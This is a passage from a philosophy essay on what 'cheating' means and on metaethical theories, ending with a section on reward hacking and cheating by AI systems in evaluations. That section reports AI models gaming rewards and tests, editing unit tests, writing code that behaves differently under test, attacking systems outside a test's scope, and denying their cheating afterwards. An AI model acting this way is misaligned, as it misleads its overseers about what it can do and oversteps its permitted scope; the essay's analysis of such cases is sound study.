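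One of their examples is justice in distribution. On their analysis, to call a distribution just is to say, roughly, that it is good, and that it has certain properties as a distribution that make any distribution with those properties good. The meaning of the word does not specify the properties. One person may think that equal shares are just and another that shares should follow merit, and they can disagree about a particular distribution while using the same concept. An analysis of cheating on the same pattern might be:

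An act is cheating if and only if the way the agent seeks an advantage in a shared activity with rules gives the act properties that make any act with them wrong.

This excludes bad manners, however wrong they are, but it does not settle whether wearing the carbon shoe is cheating. Two officials could agree on what "cheating" means and still disagree about the shoe, because they may disagree about which ways of seeking an advantage are wrong.

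Elstein and Hurka include a further evaluation in the description of courage and other virtues. A courageous act typically involves risking harm for goods that outweigh it, so we cannot identify courageous acts without a view about what is good. Green's definition of cheating also includes an evaluation in the description, because it requires the broken rule to be fair.

Elstein and Hurka also distinguish what a community calls just from what is just. To predict what its members will call just, we need to know which properties they think make a distribution good, but knowing which distributions are just requires knowing which properties really do. Similarly, an outsider could study athletics officials' past decisions and predict their ruling on the shoe without asking whether the officials were right.

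A defender of McDowell might reply that the evaluations cannot be separated in this way, because we recognise that an advantage is wrong in the relevant sense only by first recognising it as cheating. Elstein and Hurka consider a similar reply about courage. They accept that a judgement about courage can be evidence about what is good, but they hold that what is good explains what is courageous. The Spartans' stand at Thermopylae was courageous because Greece was worth preserving, not the reverse. It seems equally natural to say that hidden notes are cheating because of the advantage they give over honest candidates. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, also argues that anyone who thinks thick concepts cannot be split is committed to shapelessness. If so, the defender would also have to answer Jackson, Pettit and Smith.

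### Whether the disapproval is part of the meaning

McDowell agrees with Elstein and Hurka that a thick word is evaluative in meaning. Väyrynen rejects this in *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013), arguing that general norms of conversation best explain the link between thick words and evaluation. Bedke (2014) provides an example in a review of the book, writing that Väyrynen "deftly" examines the evidence. This would be inaccurate if the examination were clumsy, and it is also a compliment. The traditional view is that the compliment is part of what "deftly" means, while on Väyrynen's view readers infer it from Bedke's choice to use the word.

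Some of the evidence comes from people who reject the values behind a word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers people who object to the sexual morality associated with "chaste". They are reluctant to say "Isolde is chaste", but also to say "Isolde isn't chaste" or to ask whether she is. If approval were simply part of what "Isolde is chaste" states, it should be absent from the denial and the question, which don't state that she is chaste, and the objectors would have no reason to avoid them.

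Other evidence favours the traditional view. "That was cruel and not bad in any way" sounds like a contradiction, which is easy to explain if "cruel" partly means "bad". The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* calls this kind of check the cancellability test, in which a speaker explicitly takes back a piece of information and we see whether the result sounds contradictory. The results for "cheating" seem to vary. "He cheated in the exam, and there was nothing bad about it" sounds very strange, but "She cheated at solitaire, and there was nothing bad about it" does not. The solitaire example supports Väyrynen, though his opponents could call it a loose use of the word.

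### The indifferent sorter

Suppose something non-human, such as an alien or a language model that reviews transcripts for cheating, could predict perfectly which acts people will call cheating. It classifies the shoe, the calculator and the hedge correctly, but it does not care about fairness.

McDowell could accept this sorter if it has made sense of what people care about, because he did not require it to care about those things too. A sorter that calculated from the state of people's brains which sounds they would make would be a harder case for him, because it would extend the word to new cases without grasping its point. He could reply that it was predicting what speakers would say rather than applying the word.

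This reply is reasonable, because predicting what people say is different from sorting acts correctly. A club member who read the log at the maze would say that the climber ran an honest race, so a perfect predictor of the member's words would clear the climber. To classify him correctly, the sorter would have to predict what people would say if they knew all the facts. Even then, if Elstein and Hurka are right, it would misclassify acts wherever well-informed people are mistaken about which advantages are wrong.

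For Jackson, Pettit and Smith, being competent with a concept means being able to apply it correctly to new cases. A sorter that could do this with "cheating" would be competent with the concept, whatever it cared about. Its success would also suggest that there is a pattern to learn, although a sorter that studied only brains might have found a pattern in the speakers rather than in the acts.

On Elstein and Hurka's approach, calling an act cheating is partly calling it wrong. A sorter with no views about right and wrong would therefore be reporting only that people count the act as cheating. It might also come to believe that the act is wrong and still not care. Expressivists would deny that this is possible, because they think moral judgements express attitudes such as disapproval.

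If Väyrynen is right, the sorter can say that the climber cheated and mean exactly what a club member would mean. Listeners might wrongly assume that it disapproved, but its statement would still be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that such a view allows the descriptive part of a thick word to include an evaluation. If "cheating" means seeking an unfair advantage, the sorter would need to be able to identify unfairness but not to mind it.

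Cheats are good evidence that someone can judge what counts as cheating without caring about fairness. A pitcher who hides grease under his cap may know that he is cheating and not be troubled by it, but he understands that the rule binds him and that the other side is relying on him to follow it. If everyone in the league started calling left-handed pitchers cheats, he could object that being left-handed breaks no rule and betrays nobody's trust. A sorter that only predicted how people use the word would start labelling left-handers as cheats too, and would have no basis for identifying the new usage as a mistake. An alien that could raise the pitcher's objection would be judging whether people had cheated, even if it cared no more about fairness than he does.

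## Whose attitudes an evaluation depends on, and whom it binds

An alien that did not care about fairness could still correctly judge that a pitcher had cheated. It is less clear whether cheating would be bad in a universe where nobody cared about fairness. This is a question for metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what makes them true. Its main theories are easiest to tell apart when we apply them to a wrong that nobody condemns.

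A man and a dog are the only inhabitants of an imaginary world. Every evening the man kicks the dog because he enjoys hearing it yelp. He has never disapproved of this. The dog wants him to stop, but it has no opinions about right and wrong. The man is certainly hurting an animal for pleasure, but the theories differ on whether this is wrong and, if so, why.

### Subjectivism and response-dependence

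Some truths are attitude-dependent, meaning that they hold only because some being wants, approves of or cares about something. Attitude-dependence differs from the verdict-dependence of an umpire's call, because an attitude needs no official authority and nobody has to announce it. Subjectivists think that all moral truths are attitude-dependent. In its simplest form, their theory is:

"X is wrong" is true when a speaker says it if and only if that speaker disapproves of X.

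If we say that the man was wrong to kick the dog, our statement is true because we disapprove, though he would be saying something false if he said the same. Most people want our statement to be true, but its truth should not depend on our disapproval. If a drug removed that disapproval tomorrow, we could no longer truly say that the kicking was wrong, although it hurt the dog just as much. Jussi Suikkanen's *The Subjectivist Consequences of Expressivism* raises the same difficulty in reverse, since coming to disapprove of an act does not seem able to make it wrong.

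A response-dependence theory replaces the speaker with a group of responders, as in the account of green that O'Neill described:

X is wrong if and only if responders of a certain kind, in certain conditions, would disapprove of X.

The word "would" means that no responder has to be present, but we still have to choose the responders. If they are the people of the world in question, the kicking is not wrong, because the man is the only person there and he approves. If they are people with the feelings most of us actually have, it is wrong, because we would disapprove if we knew about it. It is wrong even in a world where everybody enjoys kicking dogs, since the definition refers to our feelings, not theirs. But the man could define wrongness by his own feelings in the same way, and it is hard to see why our definition is better.

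The usual alternative is to idealise the responders. Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that moral claims are about how an ideal observer would react, where an ideal observer knows all the non-moral facts and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. Firth added that the observer is normal in other respects. Without that addition, an observer might know exactly how much each kick hurts and feel nothing about it, but the addition relies on ordinary human feeling and so makes the supposedly ideal evaluator partly a typical human. We could require the observer to be sympathetic instead, but then we would have to explain why sympathetic observers count and indifferent ones don't. The natural explanation is that suffering matters, which is what the theory was meant to explain.

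### Expressivism and Blackburn's dogs

Expressivists think that subjectivists confuse expressing an attitude with reporting one. A football fan who shouts "Boo!" expresses disapproval of the referee without stating that he disapproves. Expressivists hold that:

To call X wrong is to express disapproval of X, not to say that anyone disapproves of it.

Early versions of expressivism held that moral claims, like "Boo!", are neither true nor false. In his version, quasi-realism, Simon Blackburn aims to show that expressivists can talk about moral truth as everybody else does. McPherson (2010) explains in *Against Quietist Normative Realism* that leading expressivists now combine their theory with a minimalist account of truth. On that account, "It is true that kicking the dog is wrong" adds nothing to "Kicking the dog is wrong", so anyone prepared to say one can say the other.

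Blackburn considered someone who says that if we had felt differently, it would have been right to kick dogs. For a subjectivist, this follows from what "right" means. Blackburn treats it as a moral opinion, and a bad one, because it makes the rightness of kicking dogs depend on human feelings instead of the dogs' pain. We can imagine a situation in which everyone, including us, approves of kicking dogs, and still disapprove of the kicking there. We express that disapproval when we say "It would be wrong even if we approved of it". So an expressivist with ordinary feelings will say that kicking a dog is wrong because it hurts the dog. Salinger similarly argues that whether morality depends on attitudes is itself a moral question, which we can settle only on moral grounds.

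Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit argued in 1998 that expressivism turns into subjectivism anyway. If people agree to call things wrong only when they disapprove of them, they must be able to tell when they disapprove, so the word seems to report their disapproval. But people also agree to say "Grass is green" only when they believe that grass is green, and that sentence is about grass, not their beliefs. An expressivist can say that calling something wrong likewise expresses disapproval without reporting it.

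Geach pressed a harder problem, which is that "wrong" occurs in sentences that express no disapproval. Someone can accept "If kicking dogs is wrong, then paying a boy to kick them is wrong" without objecting to either act. *Blackburn's Projectivism* argues that English contains moral sentences that Blackburn cannot translate into expressions of attitude. If this is right, his theory needs changing, but the change need not make wrongness depend on the speaker.

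Expressivism therefore gives evaluators a smaller role than it first appears to. The man's kicking is wrong because of the pain it causes, so it would be wrong even if his world contained no evaluator. Only the person who calls it wrong needs an attitude. This is a version of the speaker claim, though a more interesting one than the claim that using a word requires a language.

### Street's constructivism

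Sharon Street's theory is mainly about reasons. Schwartz and Velasco (2018), in *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, take its core to be that our practical commitments as agents make normative claims true. Roughly:

A fact is a reason for an agent to do something if and only if this follows from the agent's own practical point of view.

An agent's practical point of view consists of what she values, and what follows from those values depends on the non-normative facts. Suppose the man values being able to walk, and each kick damages his hip. He then has a reason to stop, even if he has never connected the kicking with the pain in his hip. So people can be wrong about their own reasons. But the dog's pain gives him a reason to stop only if that follows from something he values, and perhaps it doesn't.

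Street accepts this consequence in the extreme case of the ideally coherent Caligula, a character she takes from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. This Caligula values torturing people above everything else. He knows all the relevant facts, makes no mistakes in reasoning and has no values that conflict with the torture. On Street's theory, he has good reason to torture people.

The theory requires a valuer, but not a human one. A universe of stones would contain no point of view for reasons to follow from. Caligula has reasons because he values something, not because he is human, and an intelligent alien with values no human had ever held would have reasons too. If a dog's wants count as valuing, the kicked dog has a reason to run away even if the man kicking it has no reason to stop.

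Many philosophers regard Caligula as a counterexample to Street's theory. They think he has a reason not to torture people whatever he values, and that a person who could save a drowning child without sacrificing anything has a reason to do so even if nothing she values implies it. According to a comment on the blog exapologist (2013), part of Street's reply is that we should set aside our linguistic intuitions. Saying that someone has good reason to do something sounds like praise, but Street is not praising Caligula. On her theory, the rest of us still have every reason to stop him, because those reasons come from our values.

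This makes the conclusion easier to accept but does not remove it. Caligula's victims may think he is failing to see something about their pain, and Street has to say that he isn't. Christine Korsgaard and other Kantian constructivists try to avoid this conclusion by arguing that certain moral conclusions follow from every possible practical point of view. If they are right, no Caligula could be fully coherent, and the man has a reason to stop kicking. But his reason would still come from a point of view, so their version requires a valuer just as Street's does.

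### Realism

Realists deny that moral truth depends on anyone's point of view:

X is wrong if and only if X has the property of being wrong, whatever anybody thinks or feels about X.

For a realist, the man's kicking can be wrong even if no one ever disapproves of it. Minds still matter, since a dog that felt nothing could not suffer. A realist can even say that pain is bad because the creature in pain wants it to stop. The dog's wants would then help to make the kicking wrong, even if the dog made no judgment about it.

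Naturalist realists think that moral facts are part of the natural order. They might hold, for example, that for an act to be wrong is the same thing as for it to produce less happiness than some alternative. Non-naturalists think that wrongness is a property of its own kind, so they have to explain why the kicking couldn't fail to be wrong in a world otherwise exactly like the man's. Quietists such as T. M. Scanlon agree that there are moral facts, but think we can answer questions about them by moral reasoning, without a special account of what kind of thing moral facts are.

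McPherson challenges all of them with an example about poking someone called Artemis with a stick. One claim is that the suffering this would cause her is a reason not to poke her, and an opposite claim is that it is a reason to poke her. Realists think that only the first claim is true, but both mention the same suffering, so the suffering cannot by itself explain the difference. Scanlon answers that correct standards of reasoning support the first claim. McPherson replies that the quietist still has to explain what makes those standards correct, when we could easily write down others that favoured poking.

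### Etiquette and touching your nose

It is hard to say which standards give anybody a reason to comply. Philippa Foot raised this question in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972) by comparing morality with etiquette. One of her examples is the rule that people should answer a third-person invitation in the third person. Someone who ignores the rule because he thinks it is nonsense has still been rude, but it doesn't follow that he had any reason to obey it. Foot concluded that nobody had shown moral rules to be different. On this view, a man who kicks his dog breaks moral rules whatever he feels, but if he doesn't care about morality or dogs, those rules may give him no reason to stop.

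Foot later abandoned that position, as Krishna (2020) discusses in *Volunteers and Conscripts*. In a passage quoted in the forum thread *Furthering Philippa Foot*, she says critics had rightly accused her of "reintroducing subjectivity at the level of rationality" while treating the criteria of right and wrong as objective. She traces the error to her assumption that an agent's reasons had to depend on his desires. Even if the early view was mistaken, it shows that whether someone has broken a rule is a separate question from whether he had a reason to obey it.

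Philosophers now describe this difference as one between formal and authoritative norms. For Baker, in *The Varieties of Normativity*, any standard that one can meet or fall short of is formally normative, including club rules, ancient honour codes and the standards of beauty at the Miss America pageant. A norm is authoritative if ignoring it is a real mistake. McPherson (2016), in *Authoritatively Normative Concepts*, invents a formal norm called Touch Nose Move, which requires players to touch their noses whenever they move a chess piece. He doesn't recommend that anyone follow it. Nearly every chess move in history has violated this norm, but the players did not need to care.

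Authority is harder to define. McPherson imagines someone who has concluded that morality requires her to stay and help, while self-interest favours taking the money and running. She then wonders what she ought to do. She already knows the moral answer and the self-interested one, so she seems to be asking about a further "ought" that settles the matter.

Baker doubts that we can explain this further "ought". Suppose a dinner host makes racist remarks, and that morality requires a guest to confront him while etiquette requires her to change the subject. If we say that the moral requirement is more important, we are making another evaluation, and Baker asks which standard it comes from. Morality comes first by moral standards, but etiquette may come first by the standards of etiquette. If every ranking belongs to some standard, none of them shows that one standard has authority over the rest.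 McPherson thinks we would lose too much by giving up the idea, because the guest's question about which requirement to follow does seem to make sense. Baker's argument casts doubt on our ability to answer her, but she still has to choose, and it would not help her to know that each requirement comes first by its own standard.

The metaethical theories disagree about what authority a formal standard has, not about whether someone has met it. A subjectivist, an expressivist, a constructivist and a realist can all agree that the lost runner failed to reach the gate, even if nobody cares. They may disagree about whether she had a reason to keep going. For Street, that depends on what else the runner valued. If she valued an afternoon on a bench more than finishing, she may have had good reason to stop. A realist might agree because the afternoon was good for her, or might insist that finishing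 what one starts is worthwhile whatever one wants.

### A failed bomb and a cheating runner

People can say that something failed without endorsing the standard they are applying, because a standard can apply without having authority. A bomb-disposal officer may be glad to report that a bomb failed, judging it by its maker's purpose, which she does not share. Finlay's (2023) end-relational account allows evaluations relative to ends that nobody has. Finlay explains the difference between formal and more robust normativity partly by separating a claim's descriptive content from the motivated perspective behind it. Applied to the bomb, this means that the maker and the officer can state the same fact when they say "It failed", although only the maker speaks as someone who wanted an explosion.

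A villager who says "He cheated" is normally accusing the climber of something, not just comparing his route with the notice. Philosophers disagree about whether the accusation is part of the meaning of "cheated" or something listeners infer. Either way, the accusation is justified only if the climber had some reason to keep to the paths.

In *The Authority of Formality*, Woods (2018) imagines "schmetiquette", a system much like etiquette but with slightly different rules. Breaking schmetiquette is incorrect only by its own rules. Real etiquette is "in force", because a social group uses it to guide behaviour and treats those who break it as open to criticism. Woods reserves the word "formal" for standards that are in force, whereas Baker's use also covers schmetiquette. If we criticise someone for breaking schmetiquette, she can fairly ask what it has to do with her. The postman can ask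 the same about the race, but the climber, who had entered it, cannot.

Woods also separates being liable to a sanction from deserving one. A witness might lie under oath to convict a horrible criminal who is obviously guilty. She has broken the law and is liable to punishment, but punishing her might still be wrong. Similarly, if a hostage wins her family's freedom by cheating a kidnapper at cards, the kidnapper can truly say that she cheated, but few people would blame her.

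Baker, drawing on James Dreier, points out that someone who intends to play chess is committed only to following the rules enough for it to count as chess. By that argument, entering a race would not give the climber a reason to follow every rule. The rules would forbid only excessive cheating, and a runner who went over one hedge but followed the paths for the rest of the afternoon would have done enough.

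According to Woods, when a group treats a standard as its own, its members generally want to avoid being open to criticism under it, and this gives them a reason to comply. Dorsey (2025), in *Doing What's Done*, thinks that a convention can itself give us a reason to follow it, independent of any moral reason. These accounts are plausible for table manners but less convincing for cheating, because people who complain about a cheat usually mean that he wronged the other players, not only that he departed from custom.

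A view that *When in Rome…* calls deflationary explains this better. On that view, conventions change how people behave, and independent moral principles then apply to the new situation. If everyone else drives on the right, driving on the left endangers people, so the principle against causing needless harm counts against it. In the maze, the club's rules led the runners to keep to the paths and to trust one another to do the same. The climber took advantage of that trust, which is wrong if there is a moral principle against exploiting people who rely on us.

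The metaethical theories disagree about whether such a principle gives everyone a reason to follow it. Suppose the climber is as coherent as Caligula and values only winning. He has still cheated, but on Street's theory he may have had no reason not to. A realist can say that the other runners' trust gave him a reason not to cheat, whatever he valued, and so can an expressivist who disapproves of exploiting trust.

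### Standards without authority

Somebody might object that a standard with no authority is not evaluative at all. A grandmaster who never touches his nose violates Touch Nose Move in every game, but he has not played badly in any sense. If falling short of a formal standard is only a mismatch of this kind, then "It failed" is just a description until we add that somebody had a reason to care.

The example does not support so general a conclusion. Touch Nose Move is not a rule of chess, and nobody has put it in force. The rules of chess are in force for people who are playing, yet they do not seem authoritative either, since nobody is obliged to play. A careless queen sacrifice is still a bad move, as a spectator who considers chess a waste of time can see. Baker points out that chess has much of the same structure as morality, including requirements, an end to pursue, considerations for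 and against each move, and virtues such as patience. A list of conditions, such as the possible distances between a stone and a wall, has nothing comparable.

The answer for the fox cub's heart is slightly different, because no group put its standard in force. If Millikan is right, the standard comes from natural selection, and nothing similar connects chess moves with noses. That standard gives nobody a reason to act. A vet may have a reason to help the cub, but that reason comes from the cub's welfare, not from what hearts are for.

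The objector may only want to reserve "evaluative" for authoritative standards. Derek Parfit thought philosophers use "normative" with different meanings, as Finlay reports in *Defining Normativity* (2025), and they may do the same with "evaluative". On the narrower use, "The pump failed" is a descriptive statement, which makes it even easier to see how it could be true in an empty building.

The narrower use affects cheating more. Without authority, "The climber cheated" would mean only that he broke a rule that applied to him in order to gain an advantage that the others had given up, and many people would say that this leaves out the point of the word. A sceptic who follows Baker and doubts that any standard has authority could still say that the climber cheated, but only in the way the officer says that the bomb failed.

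## Reward hacking and cheating in tests of AI systems

The sensor at the maze gate recorded the climber's run just as it would have recorded an honest one. AI developers face a similar problem when they train a program by reinforcement learning. The program, called an agent, tries actions, a formula called a reward function scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the formula leaves out something the developers want, the agent may learn to score highly while doing the task badly. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming, and often cheating.

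### Two reward functions

The first formal definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They start with policies, which are rules for choosing actions. The value of a policy, written *J*, is the total reward we should expect from following it. Two reward functions are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that:

*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′)

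In other words, some change of policy raises the score on one function and lowers it on the other.

Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward, which describes what the owner wants, is 1 for each clean room. The proxy reward, which the robot receives, is 1 for a clean attic and 0 for the other rooms.

| Rooms cleaned | Proxy reward | True reward |
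|---|---|---|
| Bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 2 |
| Attic only | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 3 |

If a robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic, its proxy reward rises and its true reward falls, so the two reward functions are hackable. The robot won't necessarily make this switch, because cleaning all three rooms earns the same proxy reward as cleaning only the attic. Skalse and his co-authors stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

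If the proxy rewards the bedroom as well as the attic, the proxy and true reward functions are no longer hackable, at least for a robot that follows a fixed plan, because no change that raises the proxy reward would lower the true one. The robot may still never clean the kitchen, since it earns nothing there. An agent can therefore fall short of what its owner wants without any reward hacking.

Hacking also cannot be defined with only one reward function. If *J*₁ and *J*₂ were the same, π′ would have to be both better and worse than π by a single measure, which is impossible. If nobody wanted anything from the robot beyond a clean attic, a robot that cleaned only the attic would do perfectly and one that left it dirty would fail by that single standard, but neither could hack the reward.

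The mathematics does not require the second standard to come from a human. The definition is symmetric, so swapping the labels "true" and "proxy" would leave the same pairs hackable. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a summary of the paper for an online forum, assumes in its set-up that one function describes a human's preferences. That function could equally describe the preferences of a dog that likes to sleep in a clean bedroom or kitchen and never goes up to the attic. It could also be a list of numbers that nobody chose.

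### Choosing the true reward

If any function could count as the true reward, hacking would be very common. Skalse and his co-authors proved something close to this. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises one reward while lowering the other. When an agent can choose its actions at random, every pair is hackable unless both functions rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value.

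Under the proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, a robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. Another robot tosses a coin, cleans the attic on heads and does nothing on tails, so it earns 0.5 on average by both measures. Switching from the kitchen to the coin raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. Allowing random plans therefore makes this pair of reward functions hackable, although it was safe for robots with fixed plans.

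However, Skalse and his co-authors argued that if the agent has only a finite number of policies to choose from, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither indifferent between them all nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding a condition on how varied the policies are. Some such condition is needed because, with just two policies, a proxy that is not indifferent between them must either rank them as the true reward does, which makes it equivalent, or reverse the order, which makes it hackable.

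For almost any function used in training, then, there are endless others on which the agent could do worse as it improves on the first. In the robot example, the owner's wishes determine which of these matters. This is another instance of the source claim, because somebody's purposes have to make one of the two functions the true reward, though they could be the dog's purposes rather than the owner's.

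*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a later definition, by Laidlaw and colleagues, that gives the proxy and the true reward different roles. It covers only proxies that are correlated with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that scores highest on it earns less true reward than the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy is that of an old robot that cleaned each room two days in three, earning an average true reward of 2 a day. A new robot that cleans only the attic, every day, gets a perfect proxy score but a true reward of only 1. This definition is closer to what people usually mean by hacking, and it excludes proxies that no sensible developer would use. But it takes the true reward as given, so it leaves open where that reward comes from.

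### The boat that did not finish

The best-known case of reward hacking comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company trained to play it. The goal "as understood by most humans" is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers had assumed that a high score would reflect good racing. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

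The boat succeeded at scoring points but failed at the goal of finishing the race, and both were true before anyone watched a recording. People supplied both standards, since the game's makers wrote the scoring rule and players understood the game as a race. It is harder to say that the agent cheated. Its training rewarded points but not finishing, so it had not entered a race, just as the postman had not when he climbed the hedges. A person who circled the lagoon in a points tournament might be cheating or just playing cleverly, depending on the ethos of the game.

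*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI company DeepMind, explains why researchers can regard the same behaviour as good or bad. In one example, an agent was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over instead. This is a good sign to someone designing learning algorithms, because the algorithm found a new way to achieve the objective it was given. It is still a problem for someone who wants stacked blocks, which Krakovna and her colleagues attribute to the reward rather than the algorithm.

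They add that there is no objective way to distinguish undesirable solutions like this from equally unexpected desirable ones. Their example of a desirable solution is Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in 2016 against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 surprising cases from AI research, includes an account by David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo. He recalls that the move, which turned out to be brilliant, broke the conventions of Go so badly that players thought the operator might have made a mistake.

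Surprise is therefore poor evidence of gaming. But these two cases differ objectively once we know what the designers wanted. AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win at Go by any legal moves, and Move 37 was a legal move that helped it win. The designers of the Lego task wanted one block on top of another, but the flipped block was still on the table. Krakovna and her co-authors are more convincing about cases in which the designers had never considered the solution and would not be sure what they thought of it. The designers may not yet have settled on a standard in those cases, as Sommerville thought was often true of people who had not yet used a system.

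Another of their cases tests the verdict claim directly. An agent that was meant to grasp an object learned from human feedback, so its reward depended on what people thought of its attempts. It learned to hover between the object and the camera, so it looked to the judges as though it was holding the object. If a favourable verdict were enough for success, the agent would have succeeded at grasping. It had not, because its hand was empty. The judges' approval was only another proxy, like the rubber ball that Todd Frazier showed the umpire.

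### Three definitions from people who test AI

With language models, the question becomes more about cheating, because people give them tasks in words and can include rules. Organisations that test these models are evaluators in both senses, since they set the standard and apply it. Three of them have published definitions of cheating.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes a model as cheating when it improves its results by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives a similar definition in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*: a model cheats if it reaches a goal by an unintended shortcut that is outside the scope of the task or explicitly disallowed by the rules. AISI adds that the label does not necessarily imply an intention to deceive.

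The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) defines cheating by the purpose of a test. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman say that a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the test implements it, and solves the task in a way that invalidates the measurement. According to a background page from NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, a solution is cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if the model broke no explicit rule and neither understood nor should have understood that the solution was unwelcome.

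Suppose a model has to repair a fault in a piece of software, and the test allows it to use the internet to install the tools it needs. It finds a newer version in which the fault is already repaired, and copies the repair. No instruction forbids this, and a human programmer who did the same at work might save time. CAISI counts it as cheating, because the test was meant to measure whether the model could make the repair itself. METR could count it as cheating only by treating the open connection as a bug or by reading a restriction into the task. AISI would have to decide whether the newer version was out of scope.

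CAISI's definition is the furthest from the ordinary one. Under it, even the runner who mistook a gap in a hedge for a path would be a cheat, because his time would be invalid. This is a reasonable way to define a technical term, as the biologists' definition is for bacteria. A test that models can pass without the skill it was meant to measure is a bad guide to how they will perform elsewhere. NIST's page adds that loopholes make comparisons unfair by penalising models that keep to the intent of the instructions, a reason closer to the ordinary idea of cheating.

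All three definitions mention a rule, scope or intention that comes from people, but none requires a person to have noticed the violation. Hamin and Edelman report how often cheating produced a successful solution on three sets of tasks. The highest rate was 4.8% of runs, on a set about software vulnerabilities. They present their figures as lower bounds, which makes sense only if a run can be cheating without anyone having classified it that way.

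### One model and three results

The definition can make an enormous difference to a test's result. In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model can complete half the time. It found a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same software set-up, and the estimate depended on what it did with those runs:

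| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is at least 23 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in every row. METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

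The rows measure different things, so METR does not make the model succeed or fail by choosing one. The last row measures how often the model satisfied the automatic scoring by any means, and the first measures how often it did so without cheating. METR wanted to know how long a task the model can do honestly, and neither row quite measures that. A model that took a shortcut might or might not have been able to do the work, just as the climber's run doesn't show whether he could have found his way through the maze. Leaving these runs out avoids the guess, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

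OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication because METR had seen confidential information. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. It also warns that the wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat, so a cheating rate depends partly on the test.

### What the models said about it

AISI looked for cheating in tests of hacking skill, in which a model must find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system. Models are supposed to break in, but only within a stated scope. Every model in the analysis sometimes attempted to cheat. Common methods included looking for published solutions and attacking systems that were not part of the task. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter as well as ability.

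One test was impossible because AISI had set it up wrongly. The model was so persistent that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. The model had acted outside the test's scope, even though no legitimate attempt could have succeeded.

When AISI asked models about their cheating attempts, the models did not reliably admit to them and described them as wrong less than half the time. Some acknowledged an action that met AISI's definition of cheating but said it was allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes have been a genuine misunderstanding. The reasoning that models wrote as they worked often did not mention the cheating, though in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

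These cases differ by the ordinary standard, even though AISI can count them all together. A model that misunderstood its scope resembles the runner who took a gap for a path. One that identified an action as cheating and did it anyway looks much more like the climber, or the pitcher with grease under his cap. The comparison depends on whether the written reasoning reflects what produced the action and on what the agent was aiming at. Neither a denial nor a confession from the model settles whether it cheated, because people who cheat also deny it, and a model might call its action wrong only after the question had suggested it.

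### Tests that nobody can pass honestly

Reading long records to find cheating is slow, so researchers have looked for a criterion that a computer could apply. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) provides one by making honest success impossible. It takes existing programming tasks, which come with a written specification and unit tests (short programs that check whether the code gives the right output), and alters the tests so that they contradict the specification.

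One task is to write a function that counts the whole numbers in a range that are divisible by a given number and have as many even digits as odd ones. Between 10 and 20, the numbers divisible by 3 are 12, 15 and 18. Both digits of 15 are odd, so the correct count is 2. The expected answer in the altered test is 3, so code can pass only by violating the specification. Since the instructions gave the specification priority, Zhong and his co-authors counted every pass as cheating.

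The one-off version of the tests altered a single answer, while a conflicting version required both the right answer and a wrong one. On tasks adapted from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9% of simpler one-off tasks from a collection called LiveCodeBench. Some models edited the tests despite being told not to, and others wrote code that behaved differently when it was being tested.

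The cheating rates depended heavily on the instructions. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 and another OpenAI model, o3, both cheated more than 85% of the time under the two loosest prompts. Under the strictest, which told them to stop and explain if the tests were wrong, the rates fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. The loosest prompt asked the model to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, which was impossible, so it seems harsh to call obeying half of that order cheating. The next prompt left out the request to pass the tests, and the rates stayed above 85%. Contradictory instructions also can't explain the 54%, because the main results for the SWE-bench tasks come from strict prompts.

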